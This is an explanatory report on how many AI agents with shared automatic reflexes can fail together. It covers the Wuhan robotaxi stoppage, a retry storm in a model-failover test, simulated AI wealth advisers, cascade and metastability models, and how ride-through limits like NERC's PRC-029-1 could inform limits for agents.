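On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and later attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Express Tribune (2026), citing Reuters, reported a traffic officer's statement that at least 100 cars were involved. Other accounts range from 80 to about 200. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so many may have been unaffected, but Baidu has not published how many were on the road.

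Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reported the experience of Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road that evening. Nobody answered Lu's calls to customer service. After about half an hour, Lu heard a recorded message in the car attributing the stop to a "network issue". The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Other cars stopped in the fast lane, according to Tech Brew, and videos showed vehicles running into the back of stationary robotaxis. Police reported no injuries.

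The cause has not been officially explained. Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the findings of an investigation. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed.

The most common explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers and stopped as a precaution. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software, since so many cars stopped at once. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), written a hundred days after the event, presented the lost connection as fact without naming a source, and added that it had triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. FintecDaily, citing another outlet, quoted an industry insider who also thought that a safety self-check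 had probably stopped the cars, but who did not name a lost connection as the trigger.

Carscoops (2026) reported instead that Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop and collect data. The report relies on a single unnamed source, so it is weak evidence. If it is true, Wuhan is not a case of a protective reflex, because the cars were obeying a bad instruction from their operator. A lost connection seems more likely, mainly because it fits what passengers heard that evening from both the recorded message and customer service.

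In all these accounts, the cars all depended on Baidu's central systems, and each one stopped because of something that happened in those systems or in the connection to them. Nobody has reported that cars stopped because other cars had. On present evidence, the Wuhan incident was a common failure, not a cascade. If the cars did lose their connection, their precautionary stops were also a correlated response. Knowing exactly when each car stopped would help to rule out a cascade, but Baidu has not published those times.

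The cars' response also caused a larger share of the harm in Wuhan than in San Francisco, where failed signals had already disrupted traffic. Nothing was wrong with the roads in Wuhan. If the cars did lose their connection, that alone would not have delayed anyone. The congestion and collisions came from cars stopping in live lanes. Driving on without remote support would also have carried some risk, so it is fairer to compare stopping in a lane with a safer fallback, such as pulling over to the roadside, which Zhu said the cars should have done.

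Baidu suspended the service throughout the city the day after the stoppage. In August some passengers in outlying districts could order cars again, but Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026) reported in late November that Baidu was still running road tests to prepare for a phased return to commercial service. The government also stopped issuing new licenses for autonomous vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), which affected companies whose cars had not stopped.

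### A backup provider that never recovered

Pandey and Singh discovered the retry storm in ContinuityBench by accident while testing Google's Gemini as a backup model provider. Their software simulated a failure at the main provider and switched 100 conversations to Gemini at once. They were using Gemini's free tier, which accepted 15 requests a minute.

Gemini answered a handful of requests and refused the others. Each refused conversation retried after exactly two seconds, at the same moment as all the rest. Together they sent thousands of requests a minute, so the rate limit never reset. Eventually the computer running the test ran out of network connections, and the proxy relaying the requests crashed. After that, even the few conversations that Gemini could have handled were unable to continue.

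The original disturbance was a single simulated error in each conversation, and it ended immediately. After that, the retries alone kept the backup unavailable. This is called a metastable failure, one that sustains itself after its cause has gone. It is the clearest feedback loop of the four cases, because each round of refusals produced the next round of requests.

The setting was very narrow, though. All 100 conversations were scripted chats within one program, so they had the same code and timer and used the same backup. A paying customer would normally have a much higher limit than 15 requests a minute. Pandey and Singh also give no measurements of the storm, such as how many requests were refused or how long the lockout lasted before the crash.

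Their claim that longer and partly random waits are "necessary and sufficient" to prevent the storm goes further than the evidence. They cite 750 later switches without a dropped connection, but those switches went to Anthropic's Claude, so both the waiting rule and the backup provider had changed. At 15 requests a minute, 100 conversations would need more than six minutes to get one answer each, while the new rule allows five attempts, all within well under a minute. Longer waits would probably have prevented the crash, but most conversations would still have failed.

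Switching caused another problem in an earlier version of the test. With 100 conversations running at once, a bug mixed up their histories, so the backup received fragments of other people's conversations. Only about 28% of switches preserved the right context. The bug did not appear when only five conversations ran at once.

### Wealth advisers that sell together

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage some of the money (5% in the standard version). Each client has an agent that forms a view of 20 stocks, chooses a portfolio and trades, and its trades move prices. The underlying price movements come from real returns between 1990 and 2022. The simulation doesn't use a language model. The agents' views come from random numbers, some common to all agents, some shared by agents from the same model provider and some unique to each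 agent.

Many of the agents also have protective rules. Half reduce their holdings when prices become too volatile, and 30% sell half their holdings once a client has lost more than 15%. They check these conditions every day and sell immediately when one is met.

In one experiment, Kohli made some agents falsely pessimistic for five days, as if someone had corrupted their model provider or its data. He compared the market with an identical one without this change. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a fall of 105 basis points is a fall of 1.05%.

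| Who received the false signal | Largest fall it caused (basis points) |
|---|---|
| One of ten equal providers (10% of agents) | 19 |
| The largest provider in the business market (40%) | 67 |
| The dominant consumer provider (80%) | 105 |
| All providers, with consumer market shares | 122 |
| All providers, ten of equal size | 128 |

Spreading agents over many providers therefore limits the damage when one provider is corrupted, but does not protect against an error that reaches all of them. Eight times as many affected agents produced only about five and a half times the fall in price, probably because the simulation assumes that each additional order moves the price less than the one before.

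False pessimism is a shared fault rather than a protective reflex. To examine the reflexes more directly, Kohli ran the market without any false signal and measured how far the agents pushed it down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. Agents with 5% of the market pushed it down by 141 basis points. This was about 1.8 times as much as simulated older robo-advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client only about once a month, on staggered dates. The ratio is imprecise, with a margin of 0.79 either way.

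Using more model providers barely changed this figure. Giving the agents different thresholds, spreading their sales over time and adding a circuit breaker to their combined trading together reduced it by 63%. When all providers received a false signal, the same measures cut the resulting fall from 122 to 64 basis points. As with the solar inverters, the problem was that the agents had much the same protection rules.

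Agents' reactions to one another's sales added little to the fall in prices. Kohli calculates a loop gain, the fraction of a price fall that these reactions add in the next round. A fall grows without limit only if the loop gain reaches 1. In a deliberately harsh version of the market, with agents managing up to 20% of it, the estimated loop gain was 0.06, which would add about 6% to the original fall over all rounds. Most of the damage therefore came from agents selling at the same time in response to the same conditions.

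Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.58 percentage points, from a fall of about 40% to one of about 48%. They made the 2008 low slightly shallower, because they had sold early and started buying again before prices reached the bottom. These figures depend heavily on how the rest of the market would react. In the simulation, other investors make no decisions, and the price effect of the agents' trades fades at a fixed daily rate.

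### How strong the evidence is

The robotaxi stoppages are the strongest evidence that the problem is real, because they involved commercial agents on public roads. The San Francisco case is stronger than the Wuhan one because Waymo described the mechanism to a regulator and accepted that its cars had made congestion worse, although most of the data comes from Waymo. The harm in Wuhan is well established, but its cause is uncertain.

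ContinuityBench shows that a retry storm can sustain itself in one artificial setup. Kohli's simulation is weaker evidence about real markets, since its results follow from assumptions about how agents and prices behave. It is more useful for comparing remedies. Its finding that giving agents different settings helps more than giving them different providers is worth testing with real agents.

None of the four cases shows a full cascade among separately owned agents. A single company ran each robotaxi fleet, and a single program ran all the conversations in ContinuityBench. Kohli's simulated agents use different providers, but they follow rules written by one researcher and hardly react to one another. The clearest real cascade among separate participants is the second wave of disconnections in Virginia in July 2026, which involved backup power equipment, not AI agents.

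Such cascades may be rare, but they would be hard to recognise. Waymo initially claimed its stoppage data was confidential, then chose to release it, while Baidu has released almost nothing. If agents from ten companies overloaded an online service together, each company would see only its own failed requests, which would look the same as those from an ordinary outage.

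## How to check whether a reflex can cascade

Anyone who knows the agents' settings and the service's capacity can estimate in advance whether a reflex will cascade. The four steps are to list each reflex and the condition that triggers it, identify what the agents share, estimate how much one agent's response worsens the triggering condition for the others, and compute how many agents will have responded by the time the process stops.

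For the train-booking service with 1,000 agents, the list might begin like this (the triggers are invented, like the rest of that example):

| Reflex | Trigger | Effect of one agent's response on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The service rejects a request | Adds load, so the service rejects more requests |
| Switch to the rival | Three rejections in a row | Relieves the first service, but adds load at the rival |
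| Halt with a seat on hold | An error before payment | Takes a seat off sale for ten minutes, but causes no errors |
| Ask a human | Doubt about whether a payment went through | Lengthens the wait for an answer, but causes no doubt |

Retrying is the only reflex that directly worsens the condition that triggers it. Switching to a rival service can cascade if the rival then starts rejecting requests and its own customers leave too. Halting does not cascade, because one agent's halt doesn't cause another's. A thousand halted agents still do real damage, but the damage grows only with the number of agents that encounter an error.

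### Why agents leave when they should stay

Suppose an agent has an expected loss of 5 if it stays connected through a disturbance and a loss of 1 if it leaves. Each departure also causes a loss of 0.01 for each of the 999 other agents, because the service gets slightly worse for them. Leaving reduces the agent's own loss by 4, but it causes a total loss of 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99 across all agents, more than twice the expected loss of 5 that the agent avoided.

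The other agents' decisions don't change this calculation, because their departures harm an agent by the same amount whether it stays or leaves. So all 1,000 leave, and each loses 10.99 instead of the 5 it would have lost if they had all stayed. A more capable agent that serves only its own customer would also leave.

A large company has slightly better incentives. The largest company in the booking example runs 400 agents, so when one leaves, the other 399 bear 3.99 of the harm. The company therefore loses 4.99 in total if an agent leaves and 5 if it stays, so it still slightly prefers that the agent leave. With more than 401 agents, the company would keep them connected out of self-interest.

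A total ban on leaving would also be wrong. If an agent expects to lose more than 10.99 by staying, the group as a whole is better off if it leaves. This is the economic reason for a may-leave zone beyond the must-stay zone.

### How far a cascade runs

In the incentive example every agent faces the same loss and leaves at once. Real agents have different settings and leave at different points as conditions worsen. A simple model of this gives the disturbance a single number, stress:

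stress = initial shock + a × fraction of agents gone

The number a is how much stress would rise if every agent left. Each agent leaves when stress reaches its threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0.4 to 1.2, a range of 0.8, each rise of 0.08 in stress within that range drives out another 10% of the agents.

A shock of 0.5 drives out the agents with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5, which is 12.5% of them. If a is 0.4, their departure adds 0.05 to the stress, so another 6.25% leave. That adds 0.025, so another 3.125% leave. Each round is half the size of the one before, and the total approaches 25%.

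| a | Gone at first | Gone in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 100% |

The general formula follows from the same reasoning. When a fraction x of the agents leaves, stress rises by ax, which drives out a further ax/0.8. Each departure therefore causes a/0.8 more in the next round. Adding up all the rounds gives 1 + (a/0.8) + (a/0.8)² + …, which equals

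1/(1 − a/0.8)

as long as a is below 0.8 and some agents remain. This multiplier is 2 when a is 0.4, and 4 when a is 0.6. At 0.8 it has no limit, so any shock that dislodges the first few agents eventually removes them all. A shock of 0.5 already removes everyone when a is 0.7, because the multiplier is then 8 and eight times 12.5% is the whole population.

Near the top of this range, a small change in the value of a changes the result greatly. An operator who estimates a at 0.6 when it is really 0.7 will expect to lose half the agents but will lose all of them. A range of estimates is therefore more useful than a single figure.

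Spare capacity lowers a. Spreading the thresholds more widely also helps, because fewer agents then leave for a given rise in stress. If the thresholds ran only from 0.4 to 0.8, everyone would leave even when a is 0.4. The loop gain in Kohli's simulation of wealth advisers corresponds to a/0.8 here.

### What a rule against leaving early does

Suppose a is 0.6 and the operator forbids agents to leave while stress is below 0.55. Agents with lower thresholds now have to wait until stress reaches 0.55. A shock of 0.5, which would otherwise have made half the agents leave, now causes none to leave.

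With or without the rule, a shock of 0.56 makes 20% of the agents leave at once and ends with 80% gone. The rule does change what happens as a shock builds. If a shock grew slowly from 0.4 without the rule, agents would leave a few at a time, giving the operator some warning. The rule keeps all the agents in place until the shock reaches 0.55, and then 75% leave.

Solar inverters' trip thresholds bunched together when manufacturers programmed the inverters to trip at the boundary of the must-stay zone. The Texas rule for data centers preserves some variety in thresholds by requiring owners to set their protection as wide as the equipment allows.

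The floor's protection can also fail when something else goes wrong at the same time. If a bad software update takes a random 10% of the agents offline during a shock of 0.5, stress rises to 0.56 and the others start to leave, until about 65% are gone.

### How much load retries add

An agent that may retry k times always sends one request. It sends a second if the first fails, a third if the first two fail, and so on. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of attempts is

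1 + p + p² + … + p^k = (1 − p^(k+1))/(1 − p)

With p = 0.5 and three retries, this comes to 1.875. At the booking service, that would raise the load from 1,000 requests a minute to 1,875, above the 1,500 it can handle.

If every attempt fails, an agent that tries four times sends four requests instead of one. Retries at different levels multiply, so if the software library beneath the agent also tries four times for each of the agent's attempts, the service receives 16 requests. AI agents are prone to this because the model may retry after the code has stopped retrying.

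The formula gives only the first round, because it treats p as fixed. Extra load makes more requests fail, which produces more retries. Even so, the booking service would recover from its thirty-second fault if it could reject excess requests instantly and without using any capacity. It would clear the backlog because it would complete 1,500 requests a minute while only 1,000 new ones arrived. A service stays overloaded only if it loses capacity or wastes it.

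### How an overload outlasts its cause

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) shows how retries cause that waste. In its simulation, a server could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 9.5. A client that had no answer after nine seconds sent the request again, up to three times, while the old copy stayed in the queue. The arrival rate rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds, then returned to normal. Ten minutes later, the queue was still full.

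The queue held about 100 requests, or ten seconds of work. By the time the server reached a request, the client had usually given up on it and sent another copy, so the server ran at full speed but mostly produced answers that nobody was waiting for. It recovered quickly when the researchers cut new arrivals to 8 a second after the surge.

Without retries, the same server doesn't get stuck this way. Its queue drains whenever requests arrive more slowly than the server can handle them, and grows when they arrive faster. With retries, the server has two conditions that tend to persist, a short queue and a full one. Alvaro and colleagues use this pattern to define metastability. Roughly, a system is metastable if it very rarely moves from one such condition to the other, but quickly falls into one of them from any other state.

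A metastable failure does not have to be permanent. In one model, a full queue always drains eventually, but this can take far longer than any operator would wait. One modeled system of two linked servers would take about 10 million seconds, nearly four months, to settle into its long-run pattern.

In the single-server example, the trap appeared only when between 9 and 10.5 requests arrived each second, close to the server's capacity of 10. That suggests spare capacity is good protection, but the margin needed depends on the retry settings. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) produced a retry storm on a server with a load of 30 and a capacity of 35, using clients that retried every four time steps and never gave up.

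Farahbakhsh and colleagues also explain which systems can fail this way. They measure how far each component is from where it should be, for example by the excess length of a server's queue. Left alone, each component brings this measure to zero. The danger comes from a closed loop in which each component's attempt to recover can make the next one worse or keep it from improving. In a retry storm, the clients' retries lengthen the server's queue, and the server's answers to old copies of requests don't help the clients that are still waiting.

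They prove that a system with no such loop cannot have a metastable failure. An engineer can therefore check each pair of components, draw an arrow from one to the other wherever the first's corrective action can set the second back, and look for a loop. A loop does not make failure certain. In the retry example, making clients wait longer before each successive retry, or having the server answer new requests before repeated ones, prevents the failure even though the loop remains.

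The circuit can also run through the operator's own automation, and a list that covers only the agents' reflexes would miss it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a large gaming platform, where a program kept a minimum number of servers active. When a server stopped sending its regular signal, the program put it to sleep and woke another. After some servers crashed, the remaining ones became too busy to send their signals, so the program put them to sleep as well. Putting a server to sleep took less time than waking one, so even fewer servers were left to carry the load. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed machines were available again.

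Some links are hard to anticipate. In another cited incident, an air-conditioning failure made a processor overheat, and a thermal manager put the machine to sleep. A load balancer mistook the sleeping machine for an idle one and sent it more work, which kept it hot. The check can only find cascades through connections that someone has listed, and few software designers would have listed room temperature.

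The threshold model can also get stuck if agents return once stress falls below their thresholds. When a is 1.2 or more and every agent has left, the departures alone keep stress at or above every agent's threshold, so no agent returns even after the original shock has ended.

### Why a larger fleet is not safer

Nagaraj and Lee prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that a larger fleet does not reduce the average harm from a shock common to all its agents. In their model, each agent's harm is the sum of the common shock and a random part specific to that agent, and only the random part averages out as the fleet grows.

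In their numerical example, there is a 3% chance of a shock that makes every agent lose 1 unit, and each agent also loses 0.15 on average to individual bad luck. The expected loss is 0.18 per agent. But in the worst 5% of cases, the average loss per agent is 0.75, however many agents there are. The shock accounts for three of those five percentage points, so it adds 0.6 to the 0.15 from individual bad luck. Without the shock, this worst-case average would fall to 0.15 for a large fleet.

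How often real agents fail together has to be measured. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran the same Mistral model, they both failed 90% of the tasks that either one failed. If each agent fails 10% of its tasks, that overlap means both fail about 9.5% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from another vendor did not reduce it significantly further.

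Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found something similar when they gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how similar the rest was. If the average correlation is ρ and each agent's variance is σ², the variance of the average of N agents is

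(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. In the study's data, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would be about as diverse as two independent ones. More capable models were more alike. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but seven models are too few to rule out a modest effect.

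Counting providers is thus a poor way to measure diversity. Mixing models helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding that combining models made failures less correlated, but improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent. All this evidence concerns errors and judgments, so it applies to reflexes that the model chooses. For reflexes written in code, comparing the timeouts and retry limits is a more direct check.

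Similar behavior can also stabilize a system. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that replacing random traders with AI agents kept prices closer to the true value, because the agents all corrected the same errors. When the researchers gave every agent the same false commentary, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. An operator should therefore check whether a shared response pushes the system back toward normal (a is negative in the threshold model) or further away (a is positive).

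### Agents that react to one another

Nagaraj and Lee next let each agent pass on a fraction λ of the average harm among its peers. This multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − λ), the same formula as in the threshold model with λ in place of a/0.8. If λ is one half, the harm from a common shock doubles. But without a common shock, a constant λ creates no extra risk of a bad outcome in a large fleet, because individual bad luck averages out. Typical harm is higher but hardly varies.

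That changes if agents react to each other more strongly under stress. Nagaraj and Lee consider a fleet whose agents share no model, prompt or tool. They set λ to 0.1 in normal conditions and 0.6 in a stressed state that occurs with 3% probability. Average harm rises from 0.167 in normal conditions to 0.375 in the stressed state. In the worst 5% of cases it averages 0.292, compared with 0.173 overall, and adding agents does not eliminate this difference. Using different models doesn't help, because the common factor is the stressed environment and how agents react to one another in it.

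This result assumes that λ rises under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture and nobody has tested. The evidence on whether AI agents follow each other at all is mixed. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models did a trading task first given to finance professionals. The models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals.

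*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found much more herding. Agents drawn from 13 models chose among 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics of four and decided which to recommend. Some could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. When the counts were visible but the songs were in random order, recommendations moved about nine times as far from independent judgment as people's choices had in an earlier experiment. When the most popular songs came first, they moved about four times as far. In that version, for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did.

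The comparison with humans is rough because the people downloaded songs, while the models judged only titles and lyrics. More capable models and models designed to reason step by step herded less. GPT-5's herding came close to the human level when the popular songs were listed first. Newer agents may therefore follow each other less than most of the models in the experiment did.

The two experiments may not conflict. Hansen and Lee's models had private information of known reliability, whereas taste in songs has no right answer. Perhaps agents rely on others when their own evidence is weak, as it often is during a disturbance. That would support the conjecture, but neither experiment tested agents under stress.

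### Where the assumptions may fail

The evenly spread thresholds are probably the least realistic assumption. Engineers tend to choose round numbers and keep default settings, so thresholds cluster. Suppose the 400 identical agents in the booking example all leave at a stress of 0.6, while the other 600 have thresholds spread from 0.4 to 1.2 as before. With a at 0.6, a shock of 0.50 removes about 14% of the agents, and a shock of 0.52 removes about 89%. The multiplier formula does not predict this jump, so an operator needs to know the actual distribution of thresholds. Nagaraj and Lee's formula does not predict it either, because it assumes that agents respond in proportion to their peers and does not include thresholds.

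The threshold model also assumes that every agent sees the same stress immediately. Agents may have old or partial information. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, for example, such agents avoided a server after it had recovered. Delays can keep a cascade going after conditions improve, or make agents leave and return in waves.

An agent run by a language model may not have a fixed threshold. It may respond differently to the same error at different times, or leave early because it expects others to leave. No settings file records such a reflex, so someone has to estimate it by observing the agent many times. Farahbakhsh and colleagues' theorem also requires that a component's own actions never take it further from its goal. Ordinary control software can be built to meet this condition, but a model that misjudges its situation may violate it.

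The hardest number to obtain is *a*. Records of a past outage show how many agents left, but the total can be the same whether the agents reacted to each other or all reacted to one shock. Nagaraj and Lee point out that more such records will not separate the two explanations. An operator has to vary something deliberately, such as which agents can see what the others are doing, and then compare how many leave.

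## How to set the limits within which an agent must stay connected

The threshold model set a single limit, a stress of 0.55, below which no agent could leave. A working rule needs more detail, because someone has to measure the stress and because an agent may be able to withstand a severe disturbance for a second but not for an hour. The most developed rule of this kind is PRC-029-1, the North American ride-through standard for solar, wind and battery plants, which took effect on 1 October 2026.

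### The limits in PRC-029-1

NERC's standard *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources* covers voltage in Requirement R1 and frequency in Requirement R3, and gives the figures in two attachments. It divides the voltage zone in which a plant must stay connected into three operation regions. In the continuous region, the plant keeps supplying power as before. In the mandatory region, it must keep exchanging current with the grid. In the permissive region, it must stay connected but may block its current if it would otherwise trip.

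| Voltage (per unit) | Region | Minimum time, wind plants | Minimum time, other plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | None (may leave) | None | None |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | Mandatory | 1 second | 1 second |
| Above 1.05, up to 1.10 | Continuous | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 0.90 to 1.05 | Continuous | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |
| 0.70 to just below 0.90 | Mandatory | 3 seconds | 6 seconds |
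| 0.50 to just below 0.70 | Mandatory | 2.5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 0.25 to just below 0.50 | Mandatory | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 0.10 to just below 0.25 | Mandatory | 0.16 seconds | 0.32 seconds |
| Below 0.10 | Permissive | 0.16 seconds | 0.32 seconds |

The last column covers solar plants, battery plants, and wind plants that connect through their own direct-current line. The two sets of limits also differ at exactly 1.10 per unit, where a wind plant may disconnect after one second but a solar plant must stay connected for half an hour. This is probably a mistake, since one table in the standard has "≥" where the other has ">".

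A plant must stay connected indefinitely while the frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz. It must stay connected for 299 seconds if the frequency is below 58.8 but at least 57 hertz, or above 61.2 but no more than 61.8 hertz. It must also withstand frequency changes of up to 5 hertz per second, averaged over at least 0.1 second. At that rate, the frequency would fall from 60 to 57 hertz in 0.6 seconds, so this limit concerns short, rapid changes. The voltage limits apply only while the frequency is in the zone where the plant must stay connected. R1 lists a few exceptions, and R4 exempts some older hardware.

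### Where the numbers came from

A limit should cover the disturbances that the system will experience without requiring more than its users can withstand. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, applies this principle to high voltage in *Parameters related to voltage issues*. It says the time that equipment must stay connected should be long enough for the operator to act and short enough to limit the strain on users' equipment.

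For frequency, NERC had little evidence of what the grid needed. NERC's *Technical Rationale* reports that every frequency-related trip in the major events it had analyzed came from wrong settings or instantaneous measurements, not from a true frequency beyond what the plant's equipment could tolerate. Winter Storm Uri in 2021 had pushed the frequency to the edge of the older standard's limits, but not beyond. Simulations could have shown whether a future grid would need wider limits, but NERC did not trust the available models.

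NERC based the frequency limits in PRC-029-1 largely on what equipment could do. The standard's third draft had wider limits than IEEE 2800, a voluntary 2022 standard for large inverter-based plants. NERC's *Summary of Issues and Alternatives Considered, Proposed Reliability Standard PRC-029-1* (2024) records one expert's estimate that about 20 gigawatts of existing plants could not meet the draft limits. NERC's data suggested that about twice as many plants would fail the draft limits as would fail the IEEE limits. NERC adopted the IEEE limits, which most manufacturers already designed for. It kept the rate-of-change limit of 5 hertz per second, although some experts objected that no study had shown a need for it.

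This was a reasonable way to avoid disconnecting many working plants, but it makes the limits only as wide as existing hardware allowed. AI agents' automatic responses are mostly software, which companies can change more cheaply, so the limits for agents should depend more on what the shared system needs.

### Say what to measure, where and over what window

PRC-029-1 specifies that voltage is measured on the high-voltage side of the plant's main transformer, where the plant's power enters the transmission system. The measurement is the lowest or highest root-mean-square voltage (a kind of average over the wave) among the wires. An inverter must not trip instantly on a voltage reading filtered over less than one cycle (16.6 milliseconds). Frequency readings typically cover three to six cycles, and owners must not base settings on a reading from a single point in time.

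Much of this detail corrects faults in the older standard. NERC's *PRC-024-2 Gaps Whitepaper* found that owners had applied the voltage limits at the inverters' own terminals, where voltage varies more than at the grid connection. The high-voltage limit referred to the greater of the root mean square and peak voltage, although the peak is always greater. The older standard also left unclear whether a plant complied if half its inverters tripped while the plant stayed connected. Under the new standard it would not comply, because R2 does not excuse output lost when part of a plant trips.

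The time window over which frequency is measured matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a fault makes the grid's voltage wave jump back by 25 degrees, about 7% of a cycle, while the true frequency stays at 60 hertz. An inverter that calculates frequency over one cycle reads about 55.8 hertz and is allowed to disconnect. If it calculates over six cycles, or 0.1 second, it reads about 59.3 hertz and must stay connected indefinitely. A jump of this kind caused the false readings during the Blue Cut fire. For the same reason, the standard excludes the start and end of a fault from the calculation of how fast frequency is changing.

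In July, the European Commission (2026) put out for consultation a draft regulation that sets a separate limit on the rate of frequency change for each of several time windows. Solar and wind plants would have to withstand changes of 4 hertz per second over a quarter of a second, but only 1.25 hertz per second over two seconds. The faster change moves the frequency by 1 hertz and the slower one by 2.5 hertz, so a plant that can withstand one may not withstand the other.

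An inverter cannot measure the voltage at the connection point, so if limits are set there, owners have to work out in advance what voltage at the inverter's terminals corresponds to a limit at the transformer. ESIG's *NERC PRC-029 Implementation, Experience, and Recommended Practices* (2026), notes from an industry meeting, recommends checking this by simulating stressed conditions, since the difference between the two voltages depends heavily on the transformer's settings and the flow of power.

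### Separate "may leave" from "must leave"

After manufacturers misread the 57-hertz entry in the older standard, NERC replaced "Instantaneous Trip" with "May trip". It also named the area beyond the limits the "may Ride-through zone", which makes clear that a plant is allowed to stay connected there.

Clearer labels solve only part of the problem, because someone also has to check the settings. NERC's *Inverter Based Resource Performance Issues Public Report* (2023) found about 5,200 MW of plants with protection set to trip inside the older standard's must-stay zone. Those settings conflicted with a limit that was already mandatory, and the owners had not mistaken a permission for a duty.

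The permissive region is an intermediate one, in which a plant may pause but not disconnect. This suits AI agents, since a paused agent can remember its task and resume it, while one that has disconnected may have abandoned a half-finished transaction. But there should be a reason to let an agent pause. *Technical Perspectives on Voltage Ride-Through Requirements in IEEE Std 2800-2022*, a 2026 conference paper by Patel, Baker and colleagues, explains that IEEE 2800 introduced the region because engineers didn't know whether supplying current at such low voltages would help or harm. Little research has followed, yet transmission companies increasingly require plants to keep supplying current in that region.

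### Say how repeated disturbances count

Under PRC-029-1, time in the mandatory and permissive regions is cumulative over any ten-second window, and time at abnormal frequency is cumulative over any ten-minute window. A plant may also trip at the fifth voltage excursion within ten seconds. The six voltage dips in Virginia in July 2024 were too short and too far apart to reach these limits, so a solar plant on the same line would have had to ride through all of them.

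The older standard also used a cumulative timer, but did not make clear when it started, stopped or reset. The new one adds up time over ten seconds, which is too short for one of its limits. Plants must stay connected for 30 minutes at slightly high voltage, and separate spells of high voltage can never add up to 30 minutes within a ten-second period. IEEE 2800 adds them up over an hour.

Both standards can also be read as requiring a plant to survive an endless series of disturbances. The team revising PRC-029-1 explains in slides from ESIG's *Forum for the Implementation of Reliability Standards for Transmission (i2X FIRST)* (2026) that some plants connected through direct-current lines cannot do this. During a fault, a device called a chopper burns off their surplus energy as heat. The chopper can cool down between occasional faults, but under the standard a new set of voltage dips could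 arrive every ten seconds indefinitely. The revision, PRC-029-2, excuses such a plant once its chopper reaches its thermal limit, provided the chopper can absorb the system's full rated power for at least two seconds. The revision passed its July ballot with 88% approval, according to NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026).

An AI agent can run out of money for retries, and its customers can run out of patience. A limit on each disturbance should therefore come with a limit on the total across disturbances.

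### Say whether the curve is a set of limits or one event

Engineers often draw the voltage limits as a curve that starts near zero and rises in steps over time. Patel and colleagues show that the curve can be read in two ways. It can be a set of separate limits, each specifying how long a plant must withstand voltages below a certain level, or an envelope around a single event in which voltage collapses and then recovers along the curve. For a wind plant, this event starts at zero voltage and reaches 0.25 per unit after 0.16 seconds, 0.5 after 1.2 seconds, 0.7 after 2.5 seconds and more than 0.9 after 3 seconds.

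The two readings can conflict. Suppose the voltage at a wind plant falls to 0.8 per unit for two seconds, then to 0.3 for 0.8 seconds, and then recovers. With separate limits, the plant must stay connected throughout, because it spends only 0.8 seconds below 0.5 per unit, where 1.2 are permitted, and 2.8 seconds below 0.9, where 3 are permitted. With an envelope, it may disconnect after two seconds, because the curve has risen to 0.5 by then and the voltage is only 0.3.

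IEEE 2800 can be read both ways. Its main text seems to require a plant to survive the whole event, but an annex warns against judging compliance by laying the curve over a recorded voltage. The companion test procedures check one voltage band at a time. Patel and colleagues worry that a plant could pass each test and still fail when a real fault takes it through several bands in succession, and that simulations alone would give false confidence.

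Even with separate limits, it may be unclear whether time in a deep dip also counts toward the limit for a shallower one. Suppose a wind plant spends 2.4 seconds at 0.6 per unit and then two seconds at 0.8. The plant may disconnect after three seconds if all time below 0.9 counts together, but must stay connected throughout if each voltage band has its own allowance. Patel and colleagues read IEEE 2800 the first way, but under PRC-029-1, owners must add up the time "within each band", which suggests the second.

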